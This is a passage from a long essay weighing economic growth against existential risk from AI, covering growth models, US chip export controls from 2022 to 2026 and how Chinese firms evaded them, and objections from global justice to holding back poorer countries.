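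Ben Snodin critiqued an early draft in the second of three forum posts, the last of which is *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*. He concluded that the draft should change people's views only slightly. His most serious objection was that the model reduces the danger to one simple equation, whereas the real danger will depend on which technologies arrive first, how harmful they are and how stable the important institutions are. He took Yudkowsky's argument as an example, and thought that someone who was sure of it could learn little from the model. But he thought the conclusion that better-off people care more about preserving their future was robust.

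Snodin also gave an argument for growth that needs almost no modelling. He supposed that growth is more or less inevitable, and that it either always raises the danger or always lowers it, but nobody knows which. If it always raises the danger, humanity is doomed anyway. People can make a difference only if it lowers the danger, so they might as well speed it up. As he recognised, the argument is weak because it assumes that the effect never changes direction. Growth could easily raise the danger during the few decades in which people learn to build advanced AI and lower it afterwards.

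The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the link between consumption and danger in Aschenbrenner's early draft, although he regards the draft as the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary period of high risk, according to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*. The draft assumed that danger comes from consumption, but the most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology, and a society that consumes less doesn't necessarily stop inventing. The 2024 version makes the hazard depend on technology directly, and its authors believe that this answers him. It does answer his objection about the source of the danger, but they still have to assume that giving up consumption can reduce the danger faster than technology increases it. A sceptic like Thorstad could reasonably ask for evidence of that.

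### Progress that changes only the dates

Paul Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky the year before, took a position between the two camps in *On progress and prosperity* (2014). He agreed that economic and technological progress is enormously good for people living over the next century or so, and thought that society underestimates this. But he saw little reason to expect faster progress to improve the very long run. Physics limits how much anyone can produce, so growth has to level off eventually, and people in the distant future will live on that plateau whether their ancestors reached it early or late.

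Christiano considered the reply that a more advanced society copes better with threats. He answered that people themselves create nearly all the threats that could permanently change humanity's prospects, so progress brings these threats forward almost as fast as it improves the ability to deal with them. If the world of 1800 had magically turned into the world of 1900, people in the nineteenth century would have had much better lives, but the same events would have followed a hundred years early.

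Christiano made an exception for dangers that depend on how much time passes, such as asteroids, but put the combined chance of these and an alien visit at less than 0.01% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner differ from him mainly in thinking that the world already faces a significant man-made risk every year. Christiano wrote that people barely had the power to ruin the future yet, with the possible exceptions of climate change and an especially bad nuclear war. If almost all the danger lies in developing new technologies, and each carries a fixed risk, then the speed of development makes almost no difference to the total risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model either.

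Applying this to poverty, he suspected that reducing it speeds up progress and benefits people over the next 200 years, but he found the arguments that it improves the very long run quite speculative. But the same reasoning does not support holding poor countries back, because on his view slower growth would hurt several generations without making their descendants noticeably safer. He thought it mattered far more which kinds of progress come first.

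### How much danger growth might be worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) supposed that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year that people use it, and asked when they should stop using it. He described the risk figure as completely made up.

People in his model should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With these numbers, that ratio is ten. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000, about six times average consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer. If γ is 1, it rises so slowly that people should use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times higher and they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after about four and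 a half years, when consumption is up 57% and they have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the target multiple drops to five, below the present six, so they should never start.

So small changes in numbers that nobody knows well can move the answer from reckless to cautious. When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good extra consumption can make a life, and even infinite wealth wouldn't justify much risk. But Jones found that much larger risks become acceptable if AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, because people then gain years of life in exchange for risking their lives.

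Jones also pointed out that people in the poorest countries have more to gain from growth and so would accept more risk. He put living standards in the United States at about 50 times those in the least developed countries. If γ is 1 and the yearly risk is 2%, his formula implies that Americans should not use AI at all, but that people with a fiftieth of their consumption should use it for about 29 years and accept a 44% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, however, the formula implies that life on less than a seventh of average American consumption is worse than death. That is absurd, so it would be unwise to infer poor people's preferences from an equation fitted to the preferences of rich people.

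Jones's question also differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's because stopping is perfectly safe in his model. Each extra year of AI adds risk and nothing reduces it, so growth always comes with more risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that some growth may not reduce safety, because standing still is dangerous too.

### One world economy

These models treat the world as a single economy with one level of technology and one safety policy, if they include one at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the numbers for their simulation with countries in mind that are advanced enough to be deploying technologies that could threaten everyone, which leaves out most poorer countries.

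Slowing growth in one region would have different effects from slowing it worldwide. If Ethiopia grew more slowly, frontier technology would advance at almost the same speed, so humanity would spend about as long at each dangerous stage. Ethiopians would have less money for safety, but they have little say over how American and Chinese companies build AI. Poor countries also grow largely by adopting technology already invented elsewhere, which involves few of the new experiments that produce transition risk. In the long run, a richer Ethiopia could help pay for global safety or become another competitor, but a model without separate countries can't represent either possibility. Showing that world growth raises or lowers the danger therefore doesn't establish that growth in Ethiopia does the same.

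## The argument for restricting chips and leaving economies alone

Both sides of the debate over slower growth treat AI as a product of the whole economy. Anyone who wants to delay AI could avoid much of that dispute by restricting the advanced chips it runs on. Ethiopia could then build power stations and textile mills as fast as it liked. Neither would bring dangerous AI much closer without large numbers of these chips, which only a few factories in the world can make.

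Gwern set out the reasoning in *Slowing Moore's Law*, named for the tendency of the number of components on a chip to double about every two years. Gwern compares the industry to a bow tie, in which many suppliers feed designs, machines and materials into a few factories, whose chips go into countless products. Someone who wants a lot of influence over the system should therefore focus on the factories, which are the knot. Gwern cites a 2012 count in which 20 companies made chips at an old and fairly coarse standard, but only five made them at the newest.

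Chipmaking also depends very little on cheap labour. Gwern quotes research from 2005 that put labour at about 16% of costs in older American factories and below 10% in newer ones. Poor countries usually industrialise through work where low wages are an advantage, such as making clothing, so a limit on advanced chip factories would take away few of the jobs they might otherwise expect to gain.

One objection is that restrictions would only encourage people to build smaller factories elsewhere. Gwern replied that big factories have an enormous cost advantage, and that manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply and reliably as they make more of them. Smaller factories would produce more expensive chips, which would still slow progress.

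Gwern's warning that "Poverty kills" was about restricting chips, not holding back whole economies, since more expensive computing would also hurt people who buy simple, low-power processors. A government today could avoid some of this harm by restricting only the processors that AI companies buy by the thousand, which are very different from the ones in a cheap phone or a water pump.

### American controls from 2022 to 2026

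The nearest real test of this argument is a series of export controls that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in October 2022. BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, and limited the help Americans could give Chinese chipmakers. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, who explained that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

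The official reasons were military modernisation in China, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. BIS gave similar reasons when it tightened the controls in October 2023, saying that China wanted advanced chips for new weapons and military uses of AI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The revised rules also considered a chip's performance relative to its area, to stop buyers getting round the limit by combining many smaller chips.

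By then, some Chinese organisations were obtaining chips through other countries. BIS responded by extending its licence requirements to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. They included Vietnam, Egypt and several Gulf states. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) interprets the changes as mainly intended to preserve American leadership in AI.

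The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes three tiers. Buyers in 18 allied countries could keep importing chips without a licence. Buyers in many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and those in the most sensitive countries could expect refusal. An exception for small orders allowed each customer the equivalent of roughly 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year. Large American cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of their restricted chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

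The rule's goal, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), was to keep advanced AI models away from malicious actors while giving trustworthy foreign buyers access to the models and the chips needed to train them. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

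The administration loosened the controls on China itself in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips. The conditions mostly protect American buyers (Federal Register, 2026). An exporter must show that the sale will not use factory capacity that would otherwise serve customers in the United States, and shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States.

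The rule of November 2026 concerns Chinese companies that rent chips instead of buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how this market arose. The 2023 rules barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

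Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the maximum output of about 750 H100s. BIS also introduced licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because it thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the supplier reports the shipments.

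The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, when the Federal Register published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have a 90-day grace period to obtain a licence. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* gave the end of that period as the rule's start date.

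### Whether the controls slow AI worldwide

None of these rules limits how many chips American companies can use at home. The official announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026), describes the United States as committed to spreading American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes. It gives national security as the reason for the restrictions and does not mention buying time for safety research.

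Controls on one country could even bring frontier AI closer. Suppose the world's factories make 100 chips a month, of which American companies buy 60, Chinese companies 20 and everybody else 20. If the United States stops the Chinese purchases and the factories keep running at full capacity, the other customers can buy the spare 20. If they divide these in proportion to their existing purchases, American companies would get 75 chips a month. The companies closest to building dangerous AI would then be adding 25% more new computing power each month.

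If the factories had trouble finding other buyers, however, they would make fewer chips, earn less to spend on research and gain less production experience, so chips might improve a little more slowly for everyone. The conditions of January 2026 suggest that American officials were more worried about a shortage of factory capacity than a shortage of customers. As long as factories can sell all the chips they make, export controls mostly change who gets them.

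A longer lead would leave more room for a pause. If American companies are three months ahead of their Chinese rivals, they can pause for at most three months without falling behind. If chip controls increase the lead to nine months, they can pause for up to nine. But the controls don't make them pause, and a company with several American competitors has good reason not to.

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a worldwide limit, but it too mainly affected where chips went. It would have kept most of them in the United States and allied countries, where most frontier AI development outside China already took place. A policy meant to delay AI would have to limit the total supply of chips or how much computing anyone could use, including American companies. That would probably require a treaty. The experience since 2022 is therefore better evidence about whether governments can keep chips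 from a determined buyer than about how much a worldwide limit would delay AI.

### How much they have held back China

On that narrower question, the controls have worked only in part. Business Standard reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If China's computing power doubles every year, losing a quarter of it would set the total back by about five months, and losing a third by about seven. Either would be a one-off delay to Chinese AI rather than to the world's most advanced systems.

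The rented chips may matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they are often better than those Chinese companies can legally buy at home. The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, in an interview with the Hindustan Times, mentioned a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group had all used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China, to develop their latest models.

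Fedasiuk also pointed out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, even though no major AI laboratory has its headquarters there. This figure only roughly shows where the chips are, since a company can buy them through an office in Singapore and install them in another country. Smuggling is even harder to measure. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres around the region, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, and the company denies it.

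After four years of controls, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, many people saw it as a big step towards closing the gap between models that anyone can download and the leading private ones. The small gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence that chips matter less than people thought if Chinese companies trained their best models on the restricted chips, because it doesn't show how they would do without them. The small gap may also reflect clever engineering, or what Chinese researchers have learned from American models. Fedasiuk thinks that closing the rental route will have a major effect on China's AI industry, but that everything depends on enforcement.

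Enforcement will be difficult. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the Malaysian trade ministry had yet to receive details from operators about their Chinese customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. BIS's legal authority is also in some doubt, because it had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it did not think it already had this power.

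China can also make its own chips, which is the most direct test of Gwern's reply about smaller factories. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on chips from the Chinese company Huawei in 2027, but Business Standard reports that other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's software for training. China is evidently suffering the disadvantages that Gwern predicted for leaving the dominant supply chain, and is willing to accept them. The Chinese government set up a national fund to finance chipmaking in 2014, so the controls did not start this effort. But they did give Chinese AI companies, which would mostly rather have bought from Nvidia, a strong reason to buy domestic chips.

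Gwern imagined a world authority regulating all the chip factories, so nobody could have escaped regulation by building more in a country outside its reach. Controls against a single large rival don't prevent that. An analyst at the Swiss bank Julius Baer told The Straits Times that the market could be splitting into an American and a Chinese half, each with its own chips and models. If so, a restriction that delays Chinese AI for a few years may make it harder to delay AI everywhere later, because the chip supply chain will have two chokepoints and the United States will control only one of them.

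### The countries in between

The five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 show what happens to countries that want data centres and have no dispute with the United States over AI, though none of the five is a poorer country.

Malaysia probably has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the bank CIMB estimates that in the worst case the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. This case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.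 The economy is growing at around 5% a year, so the loss would be noticeable but small.

Malaysian ministers have been conciliatory. Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, said "We will comply" and expected the two governments to find common ground. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told operators that anyone who wanted American chips would have to follow American rules. But in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, he said that he had seen no documents showing that tenants of Malaysian data centres had traded the chips, and suggested that the United States check the buyers itself and tell Malaysia who they were.

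Singapore has more than 70 data centres. Its government said only that it was studying the rule and talking to the companies affected. An analyst at the brokerage CGS International expected investment to slow into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while companies waited to learn how licensing would work. But she thought ordinary cloud services and government projects would keep the wider industry growing.

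Brazil has larger data-centre plans than most countries. Between January 2025 and October 2026, developers of 159 projects asked for 20.7 gigawatts of grid capacity, according to JC's *Desejando direcionar até 10% do consumo de energia para data centers projetados* (2026). That is almost a fifth of the national grid's peak demand. The grid operator has approved 123 of the projects. Many of these may never go ahead, whatever the United States does, since developers often apply for more capacity than they build. In one recent round of applications, 58 of the 65 projects that qualified dropped out.

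The Brazilian government stressed that the rule required authorisation and was not a ban, and set up a task force to study it. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported that officials had not ruled out a challenge but were not particularly alarmed. Brazil's software industry association, ABES, objected in Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) that Brazilian companies would have to apply for licences case by case, while the Brazilian subsidiaries of Amazon, Microsoft and Google would not.

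That difference in treatment makes sense if the purpose is to keep chips away from China, because American companies are easier for American officials to supervise. But it doesn't make sense as a way to slow AI, because an American cloud company can still fill a Brazilian data centre with the most advanced chips. The rule mainly makes it harder for Brazilians to own such a data centre, which matters a good deal to a country that hopes to build an industry and not just supply land and electricity to foreigners.

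Some Brazilian buyers may turn to Chinese chips. Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* reports that the state computing company Serpro is negotiating to install Huawei's AI chips in its data centres. Serpro says it tested them a year before the American rule and will keep buying from Nvidia, so the rule did not cause the plan. But the rule gives other buyers a reason to consider Huawei's chips, and every sale helps Huawei gain the experience and income it needs to catch up.

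### When a limit on chips restricts an economy

Chips designed for AI have many other uses. Hospitals and drug companies use them to analyse scans and search for medicines, weather services use them for forecasts that farmers rely on, and manufacturers use them to design and test products. A customs officer can count the chips in a shipment but can't tell how they will be used. Governments that want to spare ordinary uses must therefore decide which shipments to restrict based on the quantity, the buyer or the buyer's promises.

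Limits on quantity are the simplest way to do this. Very few hospitals or universities need hundreds of top-end chips, whereas anyone training a frontier model needs many thousands. This is why the AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders. BIS removed that exception when it formally repealed the rule in November 2026, and ABES has warned that Brazilian universities and research centres could suffer under the new licences. Queiroz (2026) reports in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that a planned supercomputer for the Brazilian federal government may also need a licence.

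The exemptions in the new rule follow commercial importance more closely than human need. A data centre can provide a Chinese company with unlimited computing power for systems that recommend products or videos, as long as the computing power is used for nothing else and the data centre files the required report. A system for diagnosing disease would not qualify. BIS could grant a licence for one, but applying takes time and money, which small organisations are least able to spare.

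The threshold for remote access also applies to companies from some of the poorest countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows that BIS used an existing list of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti. Hardly any company in these countries is likely to want the output of 750 H100s today, so the immediate harm is probably close to zero. But if large-scale computing becomes a normal part of running a bank, a port or a health service, companies there will need permission for it because of arms embargoes that had nothing to do with AI.

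A government that really wanted to delay AI would face a harder problem, because any fixed limit on chips becomes less effective as AI improves. Suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a limit of 750 chips would allow what once took 6,000. To keep the same capability out of reach, the government would have to cut the limit to about 94 chips, and three years later to about 12. Eventually, the limit would affect hospitals, universities and medium-sized businesses. A chip restriction can therefore start narrow and become steadily broader while its purpose stays the same. This makes it a much more convincing way to delay AI for a few years than for decades.

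Punishing countries for weak enforcement could broaden the restriction much sooner. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under its export rules, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Restrictions on imports from Malaysia or Thailand could hurt factory workers who have nothing to do with AI. China might also retaliate. An economist at Capital Economics told The Straits Times that it could limit exports of critical minerals, which manufacturers worldwide need for ordinary goods as well as chips.

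## The objection from global justice and the right to development

Most people would intuitively think it unfair for a Malaysian furniture worker to lose a job because of American rules on chips. The objection from global justice applies the same intuition to the much larger harm of holding back a poor country's whole economy. It combines several arguments, some of which are much weaker against a limit on chips. Apart from recent work on AI governance, the literature behind these arguments is about aid, trade and debt, so applying it to AI takes some extra steps.

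### A right that most governments recognise

The Senegalese jurist Kéba M'baye proposed a right to development in 1972, as Subedi explains in *Declaration on the Right to Development*. In *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, Mussi (2026) describes the right as largely a response to the fact that many former colonies had won political but not economic independence. African states put it into a binding treaty, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, in 1981, and the UN General Assembly adopted its *Declaration on the Right to Development* in 1986.

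Article 1 of the UN Declaration on the Right to Development covers social, cultural and political development as well as economic development. Later articles give states the right and the duty to set policies that constantly improve the well-being of their whole population, and require them to cooperate to remove obstacles to development. Article 4 calls for sustained action to help developing countries develop faster, whereas a broad restriction would aim to slow their development. According to the preamble, promoting some human rights cannot justify denying others, so a government could not easily defend a restriction by appealing to other people's right to life.

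The General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 146 votes to one. The United States voted against, and Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom abstained. Governments still disagree about it. The UN General Assembly's *The right to development* (2024) passed by 132 votes to 25, with 30 abstentions. Global Policy Forum quotes Chile as saying it abstained in that year's debate because a binding treaty needed a much broader consensus and more clarity about what the right contains.

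The Declaration isn't legally binding. A treaty might change that, and Akram (2023) submitted a draft, *Draft international covenant on the right to development*, to the UN Human Rights Council. Under Article 8, each party would promise not to impair another party's freedom to set and carry out development priorities, including through trade and investment. Article 10 would forbid conduct that impairs people's enjoyment of the right, and Mussi notes that the official commentary extends this to reasonably foreseeable effects in other countries. A broad restriction would almost certainly breach both articles.

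Article 14 of the treaty would forbid governments to use economic measures to coerce a state into giving up its sovereign rights. This applies more clearly to the American threat of November 2026 to penalise countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rules than to a pure slowdown, in which the restricting government wouldn't be demanding anything. But the treaty may never come into force, and even if it does, its expert oversight body could only make recommendations. The United States, the country best placed to restrict chips, seems unlikely to join.

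The objection also has some support in binding law. The two main UN human rights treaties of 1966 recognise the right of all peoples to freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development, and the United States ratified one of them in 1992. Lawyers could dispute at length whether a foreign trade restriction violates that right.

Critics have long complained that the right to development is too vague to be useful. The political scientist Jack Donnelly called his 1985 article about it "In Search of the Unicorn". Subedi, who is more sympathetic, accepts that the Declaration doesn't clearly specify what anyone must do. But most of the controversy is about how much rich countries must do to help, for example by giving more aid. A government can doubt that it owes Ethiopia a power station and still accept that it shouldn't stop Ethiopia from building one.

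The Declaration is compatible with controls on dangerous technology. Under Article 7, all states should seek general disarmament under effective international control and spend the savings on development, particularly in developing countries. A worldwide limit on frontier AI that applied to rich and poor countries alike would fit that model quite well.

### Subsistence

Even someone who rejects a right to development may accept a right to food and clean water. In *Basic Rights*, first published in 1980, the American philosopher Henry Shue argued that some rights, including physical security and subsistence, are basic because people cannot enjoy any other right without them. His definition of subsistence, quoted in Nickel's *Poverty and rights*, covers unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care.

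Shue discussed Mark Wicclair's objection that a country might protect everyone from torture without guaranteeing them food. Its people would then seem to enjoy one right while lacking a supposedly basic one. Shue's general answer was that a right is a guarantee against ordinary threats, not just the good luck of being left alone, and that people who depend on somebody else for food may have to give up their other protections to get it.

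People can also lose their subsistence without anyone attacking them. Shue imagined a landowner in a poor village who stops growing beans and signs a contract to grow flowers for export. The landowner needs fewer workers, food becomes scarcer and more expensive, and some of the village's children go hungry. Nobody has broken the law, but Shue thought the families had a right to protection against such a deal. A broad restriction could do similar damage by raising the price of fertiliser or closing the factory where the parents would have found work.

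Shue's argument is powerful but covers only part of the harm. Subsistence is a low threshold, and once everyone in a country has reached it, slower growth no longer violates this right. The argument is therefore strongest against restricting the poorest countries, and hardly applies to making a Brazilian company wait for a chip licence.

### Harming people and failing to help them

The philosopher Thomas Pogge made the best-known case that rich countries harm the global poor rather than merely fail to help them. He argued that rich countries shape and impose rules for the world economy that foreseeably keep people in severe poverty when other feasible rules would not. Pogge's *"Assisting" the Global Poor* compares countries to pupils in a classroom. Some pupils do better than others because of their own abilities and effort, but the teacher may still affect how well they do. On his view,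 people who benefit from harmful rules have a duty to reduce the harm and compensate for it, which is different from a duty to give aid.

The argument depends on what counts as harm. In a reply to critics, Pogge measured harm against what people would have under a minimally just global order, one that fulfils human rights as far as reasonably possible. Suppose a family's income rises from $2 a day to $3, but would have risen to $6 under such an order. By his standard, the people who imposed the actual rules have harmed the family, even though it is better off than before.

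Many philosophers think Pogge stretches the idea of harm too far. *Poverty, negative duties and the global institutional order* (2008), for example, argues that he fails to separate harm done by global institutions from harm done by the policies of particular states. This is a serious problem for his account of existing poverty, since a country may be poor mostly because its own rulers steal. It is much less of a problem for the claim that deliberately restricting a country's growth harms it. If a country would have grown by 6% a year and a foreign government holds it to 4%, the foreign government is responsible for the missing two percentage points, however badly the country is run.

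Pogge's theory is most useful for judging a refusal to trade, which is hard to classify as either harming people or failing to help them. Under his test, a government can't excuse itself by saying that it only withheld its own country's goods. It harms people if it knows that its rule will keep them below a decent minimum, and if another rule would serve the same purpose without doing so.

A defender of restrictions could use Pogge's test to support them. Extinction would leave everybody's human rights unfulfilled, so an order that risks it can hardly be just. This is a good reply, but the test also requires a comparison with the alternatives. Governments could limit the companies that build frontier AI, which would keep very few people poor. The defender might answer that rich governments will never agree to do this, but their own unwillingness doesn't justify making Ethiopians poorer.

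A private funder who doubts that growth is safe, and so gives money to AI safety instead of a power station, imposes no rule on anybody. Pogge's objection therefore doesn't apply to this choice, which is the mild one Yudkowsky had in mind in 2013.

### What people are able to do and be

The Indian economist Amartya Sen, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), defined development as the expansion of people's real freedoms, which he called capabilities. These are the things a person is actually able to do and be, such as reading, avoiding preventable illness, choosing a job or taking part in politics. Income matters mainly because it helps people achieve them.

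On Amartya Sen's view, the loss from slower development is wider than a fall in GDP. A girl whose village gets electricity ten years late may leave school early, marry young and never find paid work outside the home. Sen also valued the freedom to trade for its own sake, as part of people's ordinary freedom to deal with one another. On his view, a government that forbids a sale takes something from both buyer and seller, even if neither ends up poorer.

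But defenders of restrictions could also use Sen's work. He pointed out that the governments of Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala had spent heavily on health and education, and that people there lived much longer as a result than people in several richer places, such as Brazil and South Africa. Poor countries can afford this partly because nurses and teachers cost less where wages are low. Someone might conclude that a country could give up heavy industry and still expand most of its people's capabilities.

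Citing Sen to defend restrictions on growth would be selective, because he thought that growth helped too, both by raising private incomes and by paying for public services. Kerala, one of his examples, was never cut off from the world economy, and many of its families have lived on money sent home by relatives working in the Gulf. His evidence shows that slow growth need not be a disaster if a government spends well, but that doesn't give outsiders the right to impose slow growth on a government that might spend badly.

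### Who creates the danger

Under a widely accepted principle, those who create a danger should bear the burden of reducing it. Environmental law has a version called the polluter pays principle, and rich countries also have greater obligations under treaties on climate and the ozone layer. For AI, the principle would place the burden on companies in the United States, China and a few other countries. Broad restrictions on poorer countries would instead place the heaviest burden on the people who had done least to cause the danger.

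A poor country under a broad restriction could be harmed first by the attempt to delay AI and later by AI itself. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that although companies build advanced AI mainly in the Global North and China, the rest of the world will feel its effects, and countries with weak institutions and frequent armed conflict may suffer disproportionately. They expect the countries that build AI to capture most of the gains.

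Societies sometimes impose burdens on people who have done nothing wrong, as when a health authority quarantines a traveller who has caught a disease. But the authority quarantines only people who might spread the disease, keeps the restriction as short as possible, and should cover their costs. Holding back Malawi's development to slow AI would be more like quarantining a village with no cases because the city with the outbreak refused to close its airport.

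Poorer countries contribute a little to frontier AI, for instance by supplying minerals and workers who label data. Some may also build dangerous systems themselves one day, a concern Tomasik raised about extra competitors. If they did, other countries could fairly ask them to observe the same limits as everyone else, but that possibility wouldn't justify slowing their textile industries decades earlier as a precaution.

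### Kicking away the ladder

The South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang accused rich countries of denying others the policies they had used to become rich themselves. He took the title of his book *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) from the nineteenth-century German economist Friedrich List, who compared Britain to someone who climbs to the top and then kicks the ladder away. Britain had protected its manufacturers with high tariffs, and for a time banned some machinery exports, before it began to promote free trade. The United States had some of the highest tariffs in the world for much of the period before the Second World War. Chang objected that both countries later used trade rules and loan conditions to press poor countries to give up tariffs and subsidies.

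The economist Douglas Irwin replied that Chang had looked mainly at countries that succeeded. Without studying the countries that used tariffs and stayed poor, Chang couldn't show that tariffs caused the success. This objection matters much less here than it does for trade policy, because rich countries did industrialise, and a broad restriction would stop others from doing the same, whatever policies they used.

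Hypocrisy alone doesn't make a policy wrong. A country that burned coal for two centuries can still be right about the climate. Chang's charge is more damaging when a country keeps advancing while it holds others back. A government that restricted other countries' chips while its own companies trained ever larger models would be asking for a sacrifice it had refused to make. The history also gives people in former colonies good reason to suspect that a safety argument is a cover for commercial advantage, even when the people making it are sincere.

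### People with no say

The Declaration already includes self-government, since it gives people a right to active, free and meaningful participation in their development. In 2009, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights decided a case against Kenya over the removal of the Endorois, an indigenous community, from their ancestral land. According to Mussi, the Commission held that the right to development concerns both the process and the result, and that a failure in either violates it. By that reasoning, a restriction imposed without consultation would be wrong even if it made nobody poorer.

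Nobody consulted Kenyans about frontier AI either, as a supporter of restrictions might point out. A few companies are exposing everyone on Earth to a risk that most people never agreed to run, which is a strong reason to give poorer countries a say in how companies develop AI. But it doesn't give the governments of rich countries, where many of those companies are based, the authority to decide for Kenya which risks to run and what to give up to avoid them.

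Requiring every country's consent would be too demanding, because a single government could then block any global rule. Democracies don't require unanimity at home, but they do give the losing side a vote and the chance to persuade others. The people most affected by a broad restriction would have neither. Their governments may also represent them badly. If a dictator accepted a payment to close factories, that would be very weak evidence of what the factory workers wanted.

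It isn't obvious how people in poorer countries would choose. Jones's model suggests that the poor might accept more risk in exchange for growth. But people who expect AI to take their jobs and enrich foreigners might welcome a delay.

### What African and other Southern writers ask for

African researchers who write about catastrophic AI risk share many of the fears behind the proposal to slow AI. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) challenge the assumption that countries in the Global South can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI disaster. All three were affiliated with the ILINA Program, which supports work on AI safety governance.

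The researchers describe several ways such countries could matter. Some might host supercomputers or rented data centres where companies train advanced models. Some have many workers who rate models' answers for use in training. Others have engineers who could make a freely available model more dangerous by modifying it. The researchers suggest that governments regulate these activities directly. The point about data centres has held up well, since a Chinese company reportedly trained one of its best models on servers in Thailand. Human ratings probably matter less than they did in 2023, because developers now do more of this training with automatic checks and feedback from other AI systems.

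The paper names countries including India, Singapore and Brazil, of which only India is a poorer country in the World Bank's sense. The poorest countries have more influence through their numbers. Abungu, Malonza and Adan give the example of intellectual property, where developing countries successfully promoted the idea that public health should come before patents. They also discuss climate talks, where the idea that cutting emissions would hinder growth had a large effect, and ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. An attempt to hold their economies back would very likely make them see it that way. Their governments would then have strong reason to regard AI safety as a threat to growth and to vote against it.

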